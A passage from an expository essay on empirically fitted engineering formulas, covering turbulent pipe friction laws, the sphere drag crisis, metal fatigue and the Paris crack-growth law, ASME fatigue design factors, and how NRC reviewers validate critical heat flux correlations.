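U/u\* = (0.577 ln Re + 2.50) × (y⁺)^(1.5/ln Re)

where y⁺ is the distance from the wall divided by a viscous length, the kinematic viscosity over u\*. The exponent is about 0.13 at a Reynolds number of 100,000 and 0.09 at 10 million.

Nikuradse's data could not distinguish the two laws because a small power varies almost like a logarithm. Over a tenfold range of distance, y to the power 0.1 stays within about 0.7 per cent of the logarithmic curve through its endpoints. In 1996 Chorin nevertheless told the journal *Science* that the traditional law had been "dethroned" and that engineers would have to give it up.

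The Princeton group replied within a year. Zagarola, Perry and Smits (1997), in *Log laws or power laws*, compared both laws with 26 sets of speed measurements taken across the Superpipe. Barenblatt's law with its original constants agreed poorly, particularly at a Reynolds number of 35 million. There, in the part of the flow where the logarithmic law should hold, Barenblatt's law gives speeds about 2 to 5 per cent above their fitted logarithmic curve, while the measurements were accurate to 0.57 per cent. They acknowledged that the test was not quite fair, because the constants came from Nikuradse's older and less accurate data.

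They therefore refitted the constants to their own measurements. The agreement improved a lot, but more than 5 per cent of the points were still between 1 and 2.2 per cent off. The errors also varied systematically with distance from the wall and with Reynolds number, which is strong evidence against a formula, since random measurement errors would have been scattered. A logarithm fitted to within 0.68 per cent from y⁺ = 500 out to a tenth of the radius. Closer to the wall, between 50 and 500, a power law with a fixed exponent of 0.137 fitted about as well. The comparison favors the logarithm, though each Princeton formula had to fit only a strip of the flow, while Barenblatt's had to fit most of the radius, as he had claimed it would.

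The argument about friction is less settled. Dubrulle (2024), in *Log at first sight*, agrees that the Superpipe rules out a power law with a fixed exponent, such as Blasius's. But a power law whose exponent shrinks slowly as the Reynolds number rises fits the friction data at high Reynolds numbers as well as the logarithm, if not better. Dubrulle's example is

f = 17.73 / Re^α, with α = 1.6405 / (1 + 0.35 log₁₀ Re)

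At a Reynolds number of 10 million, this gives a friction factor f of 0.0083, the same as McKeon's formula. At 100 million, about three times beyond the measurements, the two differ by less than 2 per cent. They differ by 17 per cent at a trillion, but no pipeline will reach that, so a pipeline engineer can use either formula. As the Reynolds number approaches infinity, f goes to zero by the logarithmic law and to about 0.0004 by Dubrulle's formula. Mathematicians care about this difference because friction that persists as viscosity vanishes may be connected to a conjecture of Lars Onsager about energy loss in ideal fluids.

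Engineers might care more that laboratories disagree. Yao, Rezaeiravesh, Schlatter and colleagues (2022), in *Direct numerical simulation of turbulent pipe flow*, report that a Japanese group under Furuichi found friction about 3 per cent below Prandtl's law at high Reynolds numbers, where Princeton had found it above. Simulations can't yet settle the matter, because even a Reynolds number of a million is at the limit of what supercomputers can handle. Dubrulle considers the Princeton data the best available. The value of κ is also disputed. McKeon and colleagues get 0.42 from pipes, while *On the logarithmic region in wall turbulence* lists estimates of about 0.384 for flow along flat surfaces, and nothing in the original argument implies that the two should differ.

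### The sudden fall in sphere drag

These disputes all concern one regime. At the other end of the range, the fluid moves in smooth layers. This laminar flow gives way to turbulence at a Reynolds number between about 2,000 and 3,000. The laminar formula, f = 64/Re, is exact below the transition. Extended to a Reynolds number of 100,000, it gives a friction factor 28 times too small, and adjusting its constants would not correct it.

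The drag on a smooth sphere changes almost as abruptly. In 1912 Prandtl's group at Göttingen found that their measurements disagreed badly with those from Gustave Eiffel's wind tunnel in Paris. According to Eckert (2017), in *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany*, they at first thought that Eiffel had left out a factor of 2 in his calculations. Provoked, Eiffel ran new tests and found that his arithmetic was correct and that the drag coefficient dropped suddenly at a critical speed, higher than the Göttingen tunnel could produce. Prandtl's group then fitted a nozzle to their tunnel to speed up the air, and saw the drop too.

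The drag coefficient falls from nearly 0.5 to roughly 0.1 between Reynolds numbers of about 200,000 and 300,000, according to ThatsMaths' *Life's a Drag Crisis* (2015). At four metres a second, the 10-centimetre sphere in the water tank has a Reynolds number of about 400,000 and a drag of about 6 newtons, slightly less than the 7.4 newtons at two metres a second. If the coefficient stayed the same, the drag would rise from 1.85 newtons at one metre a second to about 30 at four.

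Prandtl's explanation starts from the boundary layer, the thin layer of fluid near the surface that is slowed by friction. On the front of the sphere, the pressure falls in the direction of flow and pushes the layer along. Towards the back the pressure rises again, and the slow fluid in a laminar layer can't keep moving forward against it. The layer separates from the surface near the widest part of the sphere and leaves a broad wake of eddies. The pressure in this wake is low, which adds to the drag on the sphere.

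Above the critical speed, the boundary layer becomes turbulent. Eddies mix in faster fluid from outside, giving the layer enough momentum to follow the surface further round before it separates. This narrows the wake and reduces the drag. Turbulence also increases the friction on the surface, but friction is a small part of a sphere's total drag.

In 1914 Prandtl tested this by fixing a thin wire around the sphere to trip the boundary layer into turbulence. Using smoke, he could see that the wake was narrower than a bare sphere's would have been at the same speed. This is better evidence for the mechanism than more drag measurements would be, because he changed the state of the boundary layer without changing the speed. The experiment also shows that a single curve of drag against Reynolds number is not enough, because a small wire, a rough surface or gusty air in the tunnel can shift the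 critical speed. An engineer working near that speed has to match those conditions as well as the Reynolds number.

The Göttingen experimenters could not have found the drop in the sphere's drag coefficient by analysing their own data better. In pipes, the friction measurements rose gradually above Blasius's curve, so anyone who measured a little past a Reynolds number of 100,000 could see the trend. For the sphere, measurements up to 150,000 would have suggested a nearly constant coefficient, and a more accurate balance would have made the experimenters more confident in that result.

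### Deriving Nikuradse's curves

Wall roughness can also take a pipe into a new regime. In the pipeline above, the viscous layer at the wall is about 0.04 millimetres thick, roughly the height of the bumps on new commercial steel. Bumps taller than that stick out into the turbulent flow and add to the friction. Nikuradse studied this effect by lining pipes with sand grains, and designers have used his data since he reported them in 1933 (English translation, *Laws of Flow in Rough Pipes*, 1950). His six curves, one for each ratio of grain size to pipe radius, follow Blasius's line at first, then leave it one at a time, starting with the roughest pipe. All but the roughest dip and rise a little before levelling off at a constant friction factor, which is higher for rougher pipes.

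About seventy years later, Gioia and Chakraborty (2006), in *Turbulent Friction in Rough Pipes and the Energy Spectrum*, derived the shape of the curves from a theory of eddies that Andrei Kolmogorov had published in 1941. In that theory large eddies pass their energy to smaller ones, and the speed of an eddy grows as the cube root of its size. The derivation has three main steps:

- Eddies at the wall cause the friction by carrying fast fluid towards it and slow fluid away. The friction factor is therefore proportional to the speed of the eddies that do most of the carrying, divided by the average speed of the flow.
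- Those are the largest eddies that fit between the grains. Bigger ones cannot get in, and smaller ones are slower. Their size s is the height of the grains, r, plus the thickness of the viscous layer.
- By Kolmogorov's rule, f is then proportional to (s/R)^(1/3), where R is the radius of the pipe.

When the grains are much taller than the viscous layer, s is about equal to r and f is proportional to (r/R)^(1/3). Albert Strickler had already found this rule empirically for rough channels. When the layer is much thicker than the grains, s is proportional to R/Re^(3/4), and taking the cube root of s/R gives f proportional to 1/Re^(1/4), the exponent Blasius had found by fitting. Corrections for the largest and smallest eddies add a hump near the start of turbulence and the dip in the middle of the curves.

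Gioia and Chakraborty took most of the constants from other experiments and adjusted only one, which moves all the curves up or down together. They describe the agreement as qualitative and say the numbers need further corrections. *On the missing link between pressure drop, viscous dissipation* (2021) raises the more basic objection that Kolmogorov's theory assumes turbulence is the same everywhere and in every direction, which isn't true near a wall. It also objects that the derivation gets the right result for rough pipes only by a suitable choice of which eddies to count. Gioia and Chakraborty had already argued that the theory still works as an approximation near a wall.

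A mechanism that explains an exponent in one range of Reynolds numbers doesn't guarantee that the exponent holds in the next. For a perfectly smooth pipe, the derived friction keeps falling as 1/Re^(1/4) at every Reynolds number, but the Superpipe measurements show that real friction doesn't. A designer who matched the derived formula to measurements at a Reynolds number of 100,000 and used it at 10 million would underestimate friction by about 30 per cent, the same error as with Blasius's formula.

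Still, the theory has made a prediction that the older reasoning could not. Turbulence in a soap film is almost two-dimensional, and its energy can be distributed among the eddies quite differently than in a pipe. *The friction factor of two-dimensional rough-boundary turbulent soap film flows* (2008) applies the same mechanism to one such case and predicts that friction should fall as 1/Re^(1/2) when the walls are smooth and be proportional to r/R when they are rough. Computer simulations in the same paper tested the prediction, and *Asymptotic turbulent friction in 2D rough-walled flows* (2021) reports that friction in rough-walled soap films does follow a different rule from friction in pipes. Dimensional analysis and the usual similarity assumptions ignore how the energy is distributed, so they give no reason to expect this difference. They also do not help predict the effect of the polymers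 that operators inject into pipelines to reduce friction, which change the eddies too. A designer might one day use the spectral theory to make that prediction.

For ordinary pipes, the derivation changed little in practice. It gives the shape of the curves but not the numbers needed to size a pump, and designers already had those numbers. Commercial pipes also have bumps of many sizes, unlike Nikuradse's even sand grains, and their curves may lack the dip. Researchers are still fitting new formulas to the old measurements. *Order of Magnitude Analysis and Data-Based Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a computer search for formulas that fit both Nikuradse's data and the Superpipe's. One candidate contains 1/Re inside a term raised to the power 0.4667, an exponent selected because it reproduces the bend in the smooth-pipe curve.

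## Fatigue curves for metals

Fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads too small to break it at once. *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* (2026) attributes up to 90 per cent of structural failures to it. Pipe designers have equations for the flow, even if they can't solve them, but engineers have no such equations for fatigue. They mostly predict how long a metal part will last from curves fitted to tests on small specimens.

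### Stress and life

August Wöhler, a Prussian railway engineer, began systematic fatigue tests in the 1850s because axles kept breaking under loads they had carried for years. To make a stress-life curve today, a laboratory cuts a batch of small bars from one piece of metal and polishes them. A machine alternately pulls and pushes each bar with equal force until it breaks, and counts the cycles. The laboratory tests several bars at each of several stresses, then plots stress against the number of cycles to failure.

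Bars that look identical can differ severalfold in fatigue life at the same stress, and the scatter usually grows as the stress falls. The curve goes through the middle of the points, so about half the bars break sooner than it indicates. If a bar is still whole when the experimenter stops the machine, the test gives only a lower limit on its life.

In 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin found that much of the curve is close to a power law,

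N = A / Sᵏ

where N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress amplitude (half the difference between the highest and lowest stress), and A and k are constants for the metal. Take a metal with k = 10 that lasts 100,000 cycles at 300 megapascals (MPa).

| Stress amplitude (MPa) | Cycles to failure |
|---|---|
| 330 | 39,000 |
| 300 | 100,000 |
| 270 | 287,000 |
| 240 | 931,000 |
| 150 | 102 million |

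A 10 per cent rise in stress divides the fatigue life by 1.1¹⁰, reducing it to about 39 per cent of its original value. Underestimating the load by a tenth therefore causes an error in the predicted life about as large as the scatter between bars.

Real parts rarely carry one constant load. In 1945 M. A. Miner, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, proposed that each cycle uses up a fixed fraction of the life. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one stress and N₂ at another, it should fail when

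n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the cycles it has actually undergone at each stress. Suppose a bracket made of the metal in the table goes through 1,000 cycles a year at 330 MPa, 5,000 at 300 and 50,000 at 240. These use up 0.026, 0.050 and 0.054 of its life, or 0.13 a year in total, so it should last about 7.7 years. The 1,000 heaviest cycles are less than 2 per cent of the total but do a fifth of the damage.

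Miner's sum does not depend on the order of the loads. This makes it easy to use, but the order can greatly affect a metal's fatigue life.

### Beyond ten million cycles

For many steels, the stress-life curve seems to flatten between one and ten million cycles. Engineers called the stress at that point the endurance limit and assumed that a part loaded below it would last forever. A machine running at 50 cycles a second reaches ten million cycles in a little over two days but needs more than seven months to reach a billion, so few laboratories tested that far. Ultrasonic machines, which shake a specimen 20,000 times a second, can apply a billion cycles in 14 hours.

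The French engineer Claude Bathias used such machines to test many alloys. Bathias (2000) reported that steels can withstand about 10 per cent less stress for a billion cycles than for a million, and aluminum and nickel alloys about 30 per cent less. He found no stress below which a metal would never fail, at least up to a billion cycles. Gear Technology's *The fatigue endurance limit a myth* (2005) describes a book by Bathias and Paul Paris that reports failures after more than ten billion cycles.

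These results also show that Basquin's law can't be extended to longer lives with the same exponent. With k = 10, a thousandfold increase in life would require halving the stress. To match Bathias's figures over that range, k would need to be about 66 for steels and 19 for the other alloys. The true curve lies between the flat line and the extended power law, and nobody could have found its slope from tests that stopped at ten million cycles.

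Part of the reason is that failure starts in a different place. Cracks usually start at the surface in ordinary tests, but at low stresses and very long lives they often start inside the metal, at a pore or an inclusion (a speck of foreign material left over from manufacture). Bathias found signs of an incubation period around such defects in a nickel alloy at 450 °C. Mughrabi and Antolovich (2016), in *A tribute to Claude Bathias*, credit him with showing that in this regime most of the life is spent starting a crack rather than growing it. A better polish then helps less, and a large part may be weaker than a small bar because its greater volume is more likely to contain a bad inclusion.

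Mughrabi and Antolovich also say that Bathias proved experimentally that there is no fatigue limit at very high numbers of cycles. The evidence against a limit common to all metals is strong, but it can't rule out a limit in some alloys. A 10 per cent fall in fatigue strength over a thousandfold increase in life is also small enough for many designers to cover with their usual margin. Gear standards still differ on whether to include a limit. According to Gear Technology, the curve in the American AGMA 2001 keeps sloping down after ten million cycles, while the international ISO 6336 keeps an endurance limit.

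### The Paris law

A stress-life curve doesn't help an inspector who has just found a crack and wants to know how long the part has left. In 1955 Boeing asked Paul Paris, who had just finished a master's degree in mechanics, to make sure that its new 707 airliner would not break up as the British Comets had. He got his central idea from George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory. In an elastic material, the pattern of stress close to the tip of a crack is always the same, and only its strength varies. Irwin described that strength by a single number, the stress intensity factor K. For a crack of length 2a across the middle of a wide plate under a stress σ,

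K = σ√(πa)

so K has the odd units of stress times the square root of length. Paris argued that if two cracks in the same metal have the same K at every moment, the small zones of yielding metal at their tips are the same too, and the cracks should grow at the same rate. This is a similarity argument like those for ships and propellers. The law that now has his name is

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

where da/dN is the growth in each cycle, ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in the cycle, and C and m are constants found by fitting.

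In his doctoral dissertation, *The Growth Of Cracks Due To Variations In Load*, Paris (1962) compared several other laws that had already been proposed. For a given stress, Head had made the growth rate proportional to the crack length to the power 3/2, while Frost and Dugdale, and later Liu, had made it proportional to the length itself. These laws contradict each other, but each had agreed with the individual tests its author checked it against. Paris noticed that a single test covers less than a tenfold range of growth rates, which is too narrow to show the slope. When he plotted a whole series of tests on one aluminum alloy, the slope was close to 4.

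He also used tests in which forces wedge a crack open from its middle. K then falls as the crack gets longer, so a law based on crack length alone would mispredict the growth rates, but the measured rates still agreed with those from ordinary plates at the same K. This agreement is better evidence than another straight-line fit would have been. In *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws* (1963), Paris and Erdogan argued that a law should fit many specimens over many orders of magnitude before anyone accepts it.

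For an exponent of 4 we can work out the life exactly:

N = (1/a₀ − 1/a₁) / (C π² Δσ⁴)

where Δσ is the range of stress and the crack grows from a₀ to a₁. Suppose the crack grows by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre per cycle when ΔK is 10 MPa√m, and the stress range is 100 MPa. It takes about 51,000 cycles to grow from a = 1 mm to 2 mm, and only 41,000 more to reach 10 mm. Most of the life is over before the crack is easy to see, so the answer depends mainly on the smallest crack an inspector can be sure of finding.

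The exponent varies more between materials than Paris first thought. Ritchie (2005), in *Incomplete self-similarity and fatigue-crack growth*, gives values of 2 to 4 for ductile metals, around 10 for some brittle ones, and even higher for ceramics. He also says the law usually applies at growth rates between about a millionth and a thousandth of a millimetre per cycle. Below that range, the crack slows and seems to stop at a threshold value of ΔK. Above it, the crack speeds up as the part nears breaking.

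### How journals received the work

Paris's paper has a reputation as a classic case of wrongful rejection. In *Service load fatigue damage*, Paris, Tada and Donald (1999) say that three journals rejected it, listing them as ASME (American Society of Mechanical Engineers), AIAA and *Phil. Mag.* Paris repeated the story in a later memoir, *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, without naming the journals. UW Engineering's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021) says only that none of the leading journals published it.

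The outline is probably right, but the detailed version comes from Paris himself, and a few details don't fit. The AIAA was founded only in 1963, so he must have meant one of the societies that merged to form it. The 1999 article dates publication to 1960, but according to UW Engineering the paper came out in January 1961 in *The Trend in Engineering*, a University of Washington periodical. The work also had early supporters. Managers at Boeing's transport division backed it from the start, and ASME published his paper with Erdogan in 1963. But Paris and colleagues recall that in the late 1960s an outside panel reviewing supersonic transport research rejected the method with the words "it simply won't work".

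### Why the units of C matter

The Paris law gives crack growth as a length per cycle, and ΔK is in MPa√m, so the units of C depend on m. Suppose cracks in two metals both grow at 10⁻⁷ metres per cycle when ΔK is 10 MPa√m, but m is 3 for one and 4 for the other. In these units the first metal's C is ten times as large as the second's. If we measure stress in pascals instead, it is ten million times as large. Because this ratio depends on the units, comparing the metals' values of C is meaningless unless they have the same exponent.

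Amsterdam, Wiegman and colleagues (2023), in *On the strain energy release rate and fatigue crack growth rate*, call the law dimensionally incorrect for this reason. That is a little harsh, because any formula with a fitted constant can be made to balance. The more serious worry is that unless m = 2, C must contain a length, or a quantity that involves one, as well as a stress. When m = 2, a stress such as the metal's yield strength is enough, because dividing ΔK by a stress and squaring the result gives a length.

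If that length is a property of the metal, such as the size of the yielding zone when a crack is about to grow rapidly, a C measured on a small specimen also holds for a large structure. C does not carry over if the length is the specimen's thickness. The law does not determine which length applies.

Grigory Barenblatt, whose power law for pipes the Princeton group disputed, and Ludmila Botvina analysed this in 1981. They argued that m should depend on

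Z = σ_y√h / K_Ic

where σ_y is the yield strength, h is the size of the specimen and K_Ic is the fracture toughness, the value of K at which a crack runs through the metal at once. Ritchie tested the idea on a large collection of steels and found that m did tend to rise with Z, though with a lot of scatter. His explanation is physical. In a small specimen of tough steel the yielding zone is relatively large, and the crack advances by blunting and resharpening in each cycle, which gives an exponent of 2. In a thick specimen the surrounding metal restrains the yielding, and patches of brittle fracture add to the growth, which makes it more sensitive to ΔK.

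This would make it unsafe to predict crack growth in thick structures from tests on small specimens. If m is 4 in the structure and 3 in the specimen, and the growth rates match at a ΔK of 10, the crack in the structure grows three times as fast as the one in the specimen at a ΔK of 30. But Z depends on strength and toughness as well as size, so much of the trend in Ritchie's collection could come from comparing strong, brittle steels with soft, tough ones. A cleaner test would vary only the size of specimens cut from a single steel.

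*Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* describes the Paris constants as averages over many processes at the scale of atoms and grains. On this view, they should stay constant only while the mix of processes stays the same. Physicists are still working on how these processes produce the law. Lomakin and Koivisto (2025), in *Crack propagation by activated avalanches during creep and fatigue*, treat the crack front as an elastic line that advances in sudden jumps. They use this to explain why a crack grows faster when the load drops further between peaks, even though this lowers the average stress. The Paris law fits that observation, since a lower minimum raises ΔK, but doesn't explain it.

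### Short cracks

Engineers usually fit the Paris law to cracks several millimetres long, and very short ones don't follow it. *The Behavior of Short and Long Fatigue Cracks* (1988) reports tests on three steels and an aluminum alloy. Cracks of 0.2 to 1 mm grew much faster than long ones at the same ΔK, and the difference disappeared at lengths between 1 and 2 mm. Cook (1992), in *The Growth of Short Fatigue Cracks in an Aluminium Alloy*, found that short cracks grew even at ΔK below the threshold at which long ones stop, so a designer who relied on that threshold would have wrongly expected them not to grow.

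One reason is crack closure, which Wolf Elber discovered as a student in Germany in the late 1960s. As a crack advances, it leaves stretched and roughened metal behind it, so its two faces touch before the load reaches its minimum. While they are touching, the tip is exposed to less of the change in load. A short crack has little of this surface behind it, so its tip is exposed to nearly the whole change. The yielding zone at a short crack's tip can also be large compared with the crack, and then Paris's original argument no longer applies.

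The error can be large because a crack is short for most of its life. In the example above, the Paris law predicts about 405,000 cycles for growth from 0.2 mm to 1 mm and only 91,000 from there to 10 mm, so about 80 per cent of the predicted life is in the range where the law is least reliable. If the crack grew five times as fast as predicted below 1 mm, the total would drop from 496,000 cycles to about 172,000.

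Closure does not fully explain crack growth rates. Paris and colleagues describe precise measurements of long cracks near the threshold by Keith Donald, who co-wrote the 1999 paper. The growth rates did not match the range of K over which the crack was open, so something must still be happening at the tip while the faces touch behind it. They proposed that the crack closes slightly behind the tip, not at the tip itself. A simple formula based on this brought the data for several aluminum alloys much closer to one curve.

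### Overloads and the Comet

A single heavy load can slow a crack's growth for many cycles. It stretches the metal ahead of the crack tip, and when the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched part and holds the crack shut. Miner's sum counts the same load as extra damage. In 1962 Paris called existing attempts to add up damage under changing loads naive and inadequate given their importance. In 1999 he and his colleagues called his own attempt "embarrassingly naive" and said the need was still not fully met.

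The most famous case of a misleading overload is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. At cruising height, the pressure in its cabin was about 0.56 atmospheres higher than outside, a difference known as the working pressure, P. According to a letter in the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Readers letters*, de Havilland loaded a test section from the front of the cabin about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P, and 2,000 times to slightly more than P. It later put the same section through 16,000 cycles at P to check for fatigue. According to the Japanese Failure Knowledge Database, cracks first appeared after 18,000 cycles, which agrees with the letter if it includes the earlier 2,000. The database also states that the designers inferred a life of more than 10,000 flights.

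In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights. In April another was lost near Naples after 900. Government engineers at Farnborough then put the fuselage of a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized the cabin. It burst from the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including about 1,230 made in service. Lord Cohen's official inquiry concluded in its *Report on the Accident to Comet G-ALYP* that fatigue of the pressure cabin had caused the Elba accident.

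The longest of these three lives is 3.4 times the shortest, which is not unusual for fatigue. The test section lasted at least five times as long as the Farnborough fuselage and 12 to 18 times as long as the aircraft that crashed. The 30 overloads probably lengthened its life. They made the metal yield at the corners of the windows, where stress is highest. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal squeezed the yielded metal into compression, and every later cycle at P had to overcome that compression before it could put the corner in tension. Aircraft in service had not had the same overloads, so the test section no longer represented them.

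Under Miner's sum with an exponent of 10, one cycle at 2P does as much damage as 1,024 cycles at P. An engineer using this sum would have concluded that the overloads made the test more severe and its result more conservative. Cohen found that de Havilland had followed good practice at the time, and did not blame the company for thinking that a strong static test also guarded against fatigue.

Overloads can be useful when every aircraft gets them. After a US Air Force F-111 crashed in late 1969, engineers loaded the other aircraft heavily on the ground. Any aircraft that survived could not contain a crack above a certain size. The engineers then calculated how long a crack of that size would take to grow dangerous. According to Paris's memoir, this success led the Air Force to require crack-growth calculations for all its aircraft, and the civil authorities soon followed.

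The calculations still had to account for the way heavy loads in flight slow crack growth, because ignoring it gave lives too short to be practical. Wheeler's method for the F-111 reduced the growth rate while a crack crossed the zone that an overload had stretched. The reduction depended on an exponent, which he fitted to tests with similar loads. Amsterdam and colleagues write that predictions for varying loads are still so poor that an aircraft must be limited to the kind of use its full-scale fatigue test covered. They replaced ΔK with a quantity based on the elastic energy that the crack releases. They tested 61 plates of one aluminum alloy, using 13 ratios of lowest to highest stress, and also tried the method on load histories typical of aircraft wings.

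### From a mean curve to a design curve

Designers of pressure vessels can't use an average fatigue curve, because half the specimens fail before reaching it. The ASME code for nuclear vessels and pipes started from average curves for small, polished specimens, tested in air at room temperature, and corrected them for the effect of a steady load. It then derived two lower curves, one by dividing the stress by 2 at every point and the other by dividing the number of cycles by 20. The design curve follows whichever is lower.

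Each factor governs a different part of the curve. At short lives the metal yields in every cycle, and life varies roughly as stress to the power −2. Dividing the life by 20 then lowers the permitted stress by a factor of about 4.5, so the factor on cycles governs. At long lives the curve is much flatter. With an exponent of 10, dividing the life by 20 lowers the stress by only a quarter, so the factor of 2 on stress governs, and applying it is equivalent to dividing the life by about 1,000. Both factors allow for the differences between laboratory bars and real components. A factor on cycles would allow for them poorly at long lives, where a small loss of strength can greatly shorten the life.

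The code's authors got the 20 by multiplying allowances for separate effects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reconsidered them in NUREG/CR-6909, published in 2007 as NRC's *Effect of LWR Coolant Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials*. (LWR stands for light-water reactor, the common type that ordinary water cools.)

| Effect on life | Original allowance | 2007 estimate |
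|---|---|---|
| Scatter and variation between batches | 2.0 | 2.1–2.8 |
| Size of the component | 2.5 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Surface finish and atmosphere | 4.0 | 2.0–3.5 |
| Order of the loads | none | 1.2–2.0 |
| All together | 20 | 6–27 |

The factor of 20 is therefore mostly not a safety margin. A rough, full-size component from a weak batch might need nearly all of the factor, and the people who wrote the code did not expect a vessel to last 20 times its design life. But few components are at the bad end of every row. Using the reasoning behind a statistical tolerance limit, the NRC report combined the ranges in a simulation and found that a factor of 12 would cover about 95 per cent of cases.

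### Reactor water

In the original allowance, "atmosphere" meant ordinary factory air as opposed to laboratory air, and did not include hot water. When experimenters later tested the same steels in water at reactor temperatures, fatigue lives were often several times shorter than in air, and more than ten times shorter under the worst conditions. *The Effect of LWR Coolant Environments on the Fatigue Life*, a conference paper that reviews these data, lists temperature, dissolved oxygen and the speed of straining among the variables that matter. Slow straining is worse because it gives the water more time to act on freshly exposed metal in each cycle, so tests run quickly to save time would have missed much of the effect.

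NUREG/CR-6909 deals with this by means of a correction factor, F_en, which is the life in air at room temperature divided by the life in water. For stainless steel between 150 and 325 °C, and for strain rates between 0.0004 and 0.4 per cent a second, the 2007 formula is

F_en = exp[0.734 + 0.281 × (T − 150)/175 × ln(0.4/r)]

where T is the temperature in °C and r is the strain rate in per cent per second. At 300 °C and a rate of 0.001, F_en is 8.8. The engineer works out each term of Miner's sum from the design curve for air and multiplies it by F_en. A pipe that had used up a tenth of its permitted life by the old calculation has used up 88 per cent of it by the new one.

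When straining is fast or the water is cooler, the formula's second term disappears, but the constant 0.734 keeps F_en at about 2.1, even where the water should have almost no effect. Chopra and Stevens (2018), in *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials*, the first revision of NUREG/CR-6909, refitted the formulas to a much larger data set and changed their form so that F_en falls towards 1 under mild conditions.

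Some engineers have objected that the corrected sums are high for parts that have given little trouble in operating reactors. Other steps in the calculation may already be cautious. For instance, designers may assume more frequent or severe temperature changes than the plants go through. This record doesn't show that the water is harmless, since the laboratory tests compared the same steels in air and in water.

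## How regulators and building codes set the range of a formula

Reactor designers use another kind of fitted formula to predict how much heat a fuel rod can give off before the boiling water around it stops cooling it properly. The NRC reviews the tests behind each formula and sets the range of conditions in which designers may use it. Structural engineers based a formula for the strength of concrete beams on tests of beams that averaged about a foot deep, but for more than fifty years the main American concrete code let designers apply it to slabs of any thickness.

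### Boiling that stops cooling

In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water flows past the cladding, the thin metal tubes that contain the uranium fuel. Where the water boils, small bubbles form on the cladding, grow and break away, and cooler liquid takes their place. This process, called nucleate boiling, stirs the water next to the metal and removes heat efficiently. Above a certain heat flux (the power per square metre of surface), called the critical heat flux, the bubbles seem to crowd together and keep the liquid away from the metal. Heat then has to cross a layer of steam, which conducts it badly. The fuel goes on producing heat at almost the same rate, so the cladding gets hotter and may weaken or melt.

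In a boiling-water reactor, the usual danger is dryout, the loss of the thin film of water that covers the fuel rod. Steam and droplets flow past the film. Evaporation and droplets torn off by the steam thin it, while other droplets land on it and replenish it. If the film disappears, the rod's temperature rises less sharply than in a pressurized-water reactor, but the fuel will still fail if the rod stays dry for long.

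Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues write in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (2019), NRC draft NUREG/KM-0013, that nobody fully understands what finally causes the departure from nucleate boiling. A typical formula for critical heat flux has five to ten variables, including the pressure, the flow, the steam's share of the flow and the distance between the grids that hold the rods apart. Physics often suggests the form of the equation, but the coefficients come from experiments.

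NRC reviewers treat even the more physical formulas as empirical ones that "should not be used outside of the range of their validation database". Kaizer and colleagues go further and say that a reviewer would have no reason to reject a formula that somebody had guessed entirely, coefficients included, as long as it passed proper tests, behaved sensibly over its intended range and had a known error.

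### What an NRC reviewer checks

NUREG/KM-0013, a textbook rather than a regulation, explains what NRC staff have learned from forty years of reviewing these formulas.

Experimenters use bundles of electrically heated rods with the same dimensions as real fuel. A full bundle for a pressurized-water reactor, often 17 rods by 17, would need too much power, so laboratories test 5 by 5 or 6 by 6 bundles. They stopped using 4 by 4 bundles because the unheated wall around such a small bundle affects the water in the middle. The grids have to match those in the reactor closely, because their small vanes stir the water and a slight change in the vanes can have a large effect on the critical heat flux.

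In each test, the experimenters hold the pressure, flow and inlet temperature steady and slowly raise the power until the reading from a temperature sensor inside a rod jumps by about 11 to 28 °C in under a second. They repeat some tests several times during the program to see how much the results vary under the same conditions. Ideally they would also run the tests in random order, but large pressure swings strain the equipment, so they usually randomize within groups of tests.

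The analysts then fit the coefficients to 70 or 80 per cent of the results and keep the rest for validation. A formula nearly always does better on the data it was fitted to than on new data. Kaizer and colleagues put the difference at 2 to 3 per cent of extra uncertainty even for a well-made formula.

A computer program that divides a 5 by 5 bundle into 36 channels and 48 heights produces 1,728 predictions of critical heat flux for one test. A reactor designer won't know in advance where a rod would overheat, so the designer looks for the place with the lowest ratio of predicted critical heat flux to actual heat flux. Reviewers want the formula's error calculated in the same way, even though the experimenters know roughly where the rod overheated and could compare the measurement with the prediction for that spot. Reviewers also count the program as part of the correlation, because it supplies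 the local flow and steam content that go into the formula. Anyone who switches to a different program has to validate the formula again.

The stated range is usually a minimum and a maximum for each variable, which together form a box. One engineer described the region where designers expect to use a formula as a "hyper-jelly bean" inside this box. A computer can easily check the limits, but the box can include conditions far from any test. For example, if all the low-pressure tests had low flow and all the high-pressure tests had high flow, low pressure with high flow would be within both limits but far from any data. Reviewers look for such gaps by plotting the tests for every pair of variables, which takes 15 plots for six variables. They can still miss gaps that appear only when three or more variables are considered together.

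If a reactor might reach conditions in a part of the formula's range with few tests, the applicant has to justify using the formula there, for example by showing that it errs on the safe side. Many of these formulas give a critical heat flux of zero when the flow is zero, although still water can remove a good deal of heat. If conditions fall outside the range, the computer program marks the result as an error, and the strictest programs stop the calculation.

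### Working out the limit

A formula that is right on average will overestimate the critical heat flux about half the time. For pressurized-water reactors, the NRC's usual criterion is a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach the boiling transition during normal operation or expected disturbances.

Suppose 300 validation tests give ratios of measured to predicted critical heat flux with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If these were the exact values for all possible tests, and the ratios followed a normal distribution, 95 per cent of them would be above

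1.00 − 1.645 × 0.08 = 0.868

But both values are estimates. The mean is uncertain by 0.08/√300, or 0.0046, and the standard deviation by about 0.08/√600, or 0.0033. Combining the two gives the uncertainty in the 0.868:

√(0.0046² + (1.645 × 0.0033)²) = 0.0071

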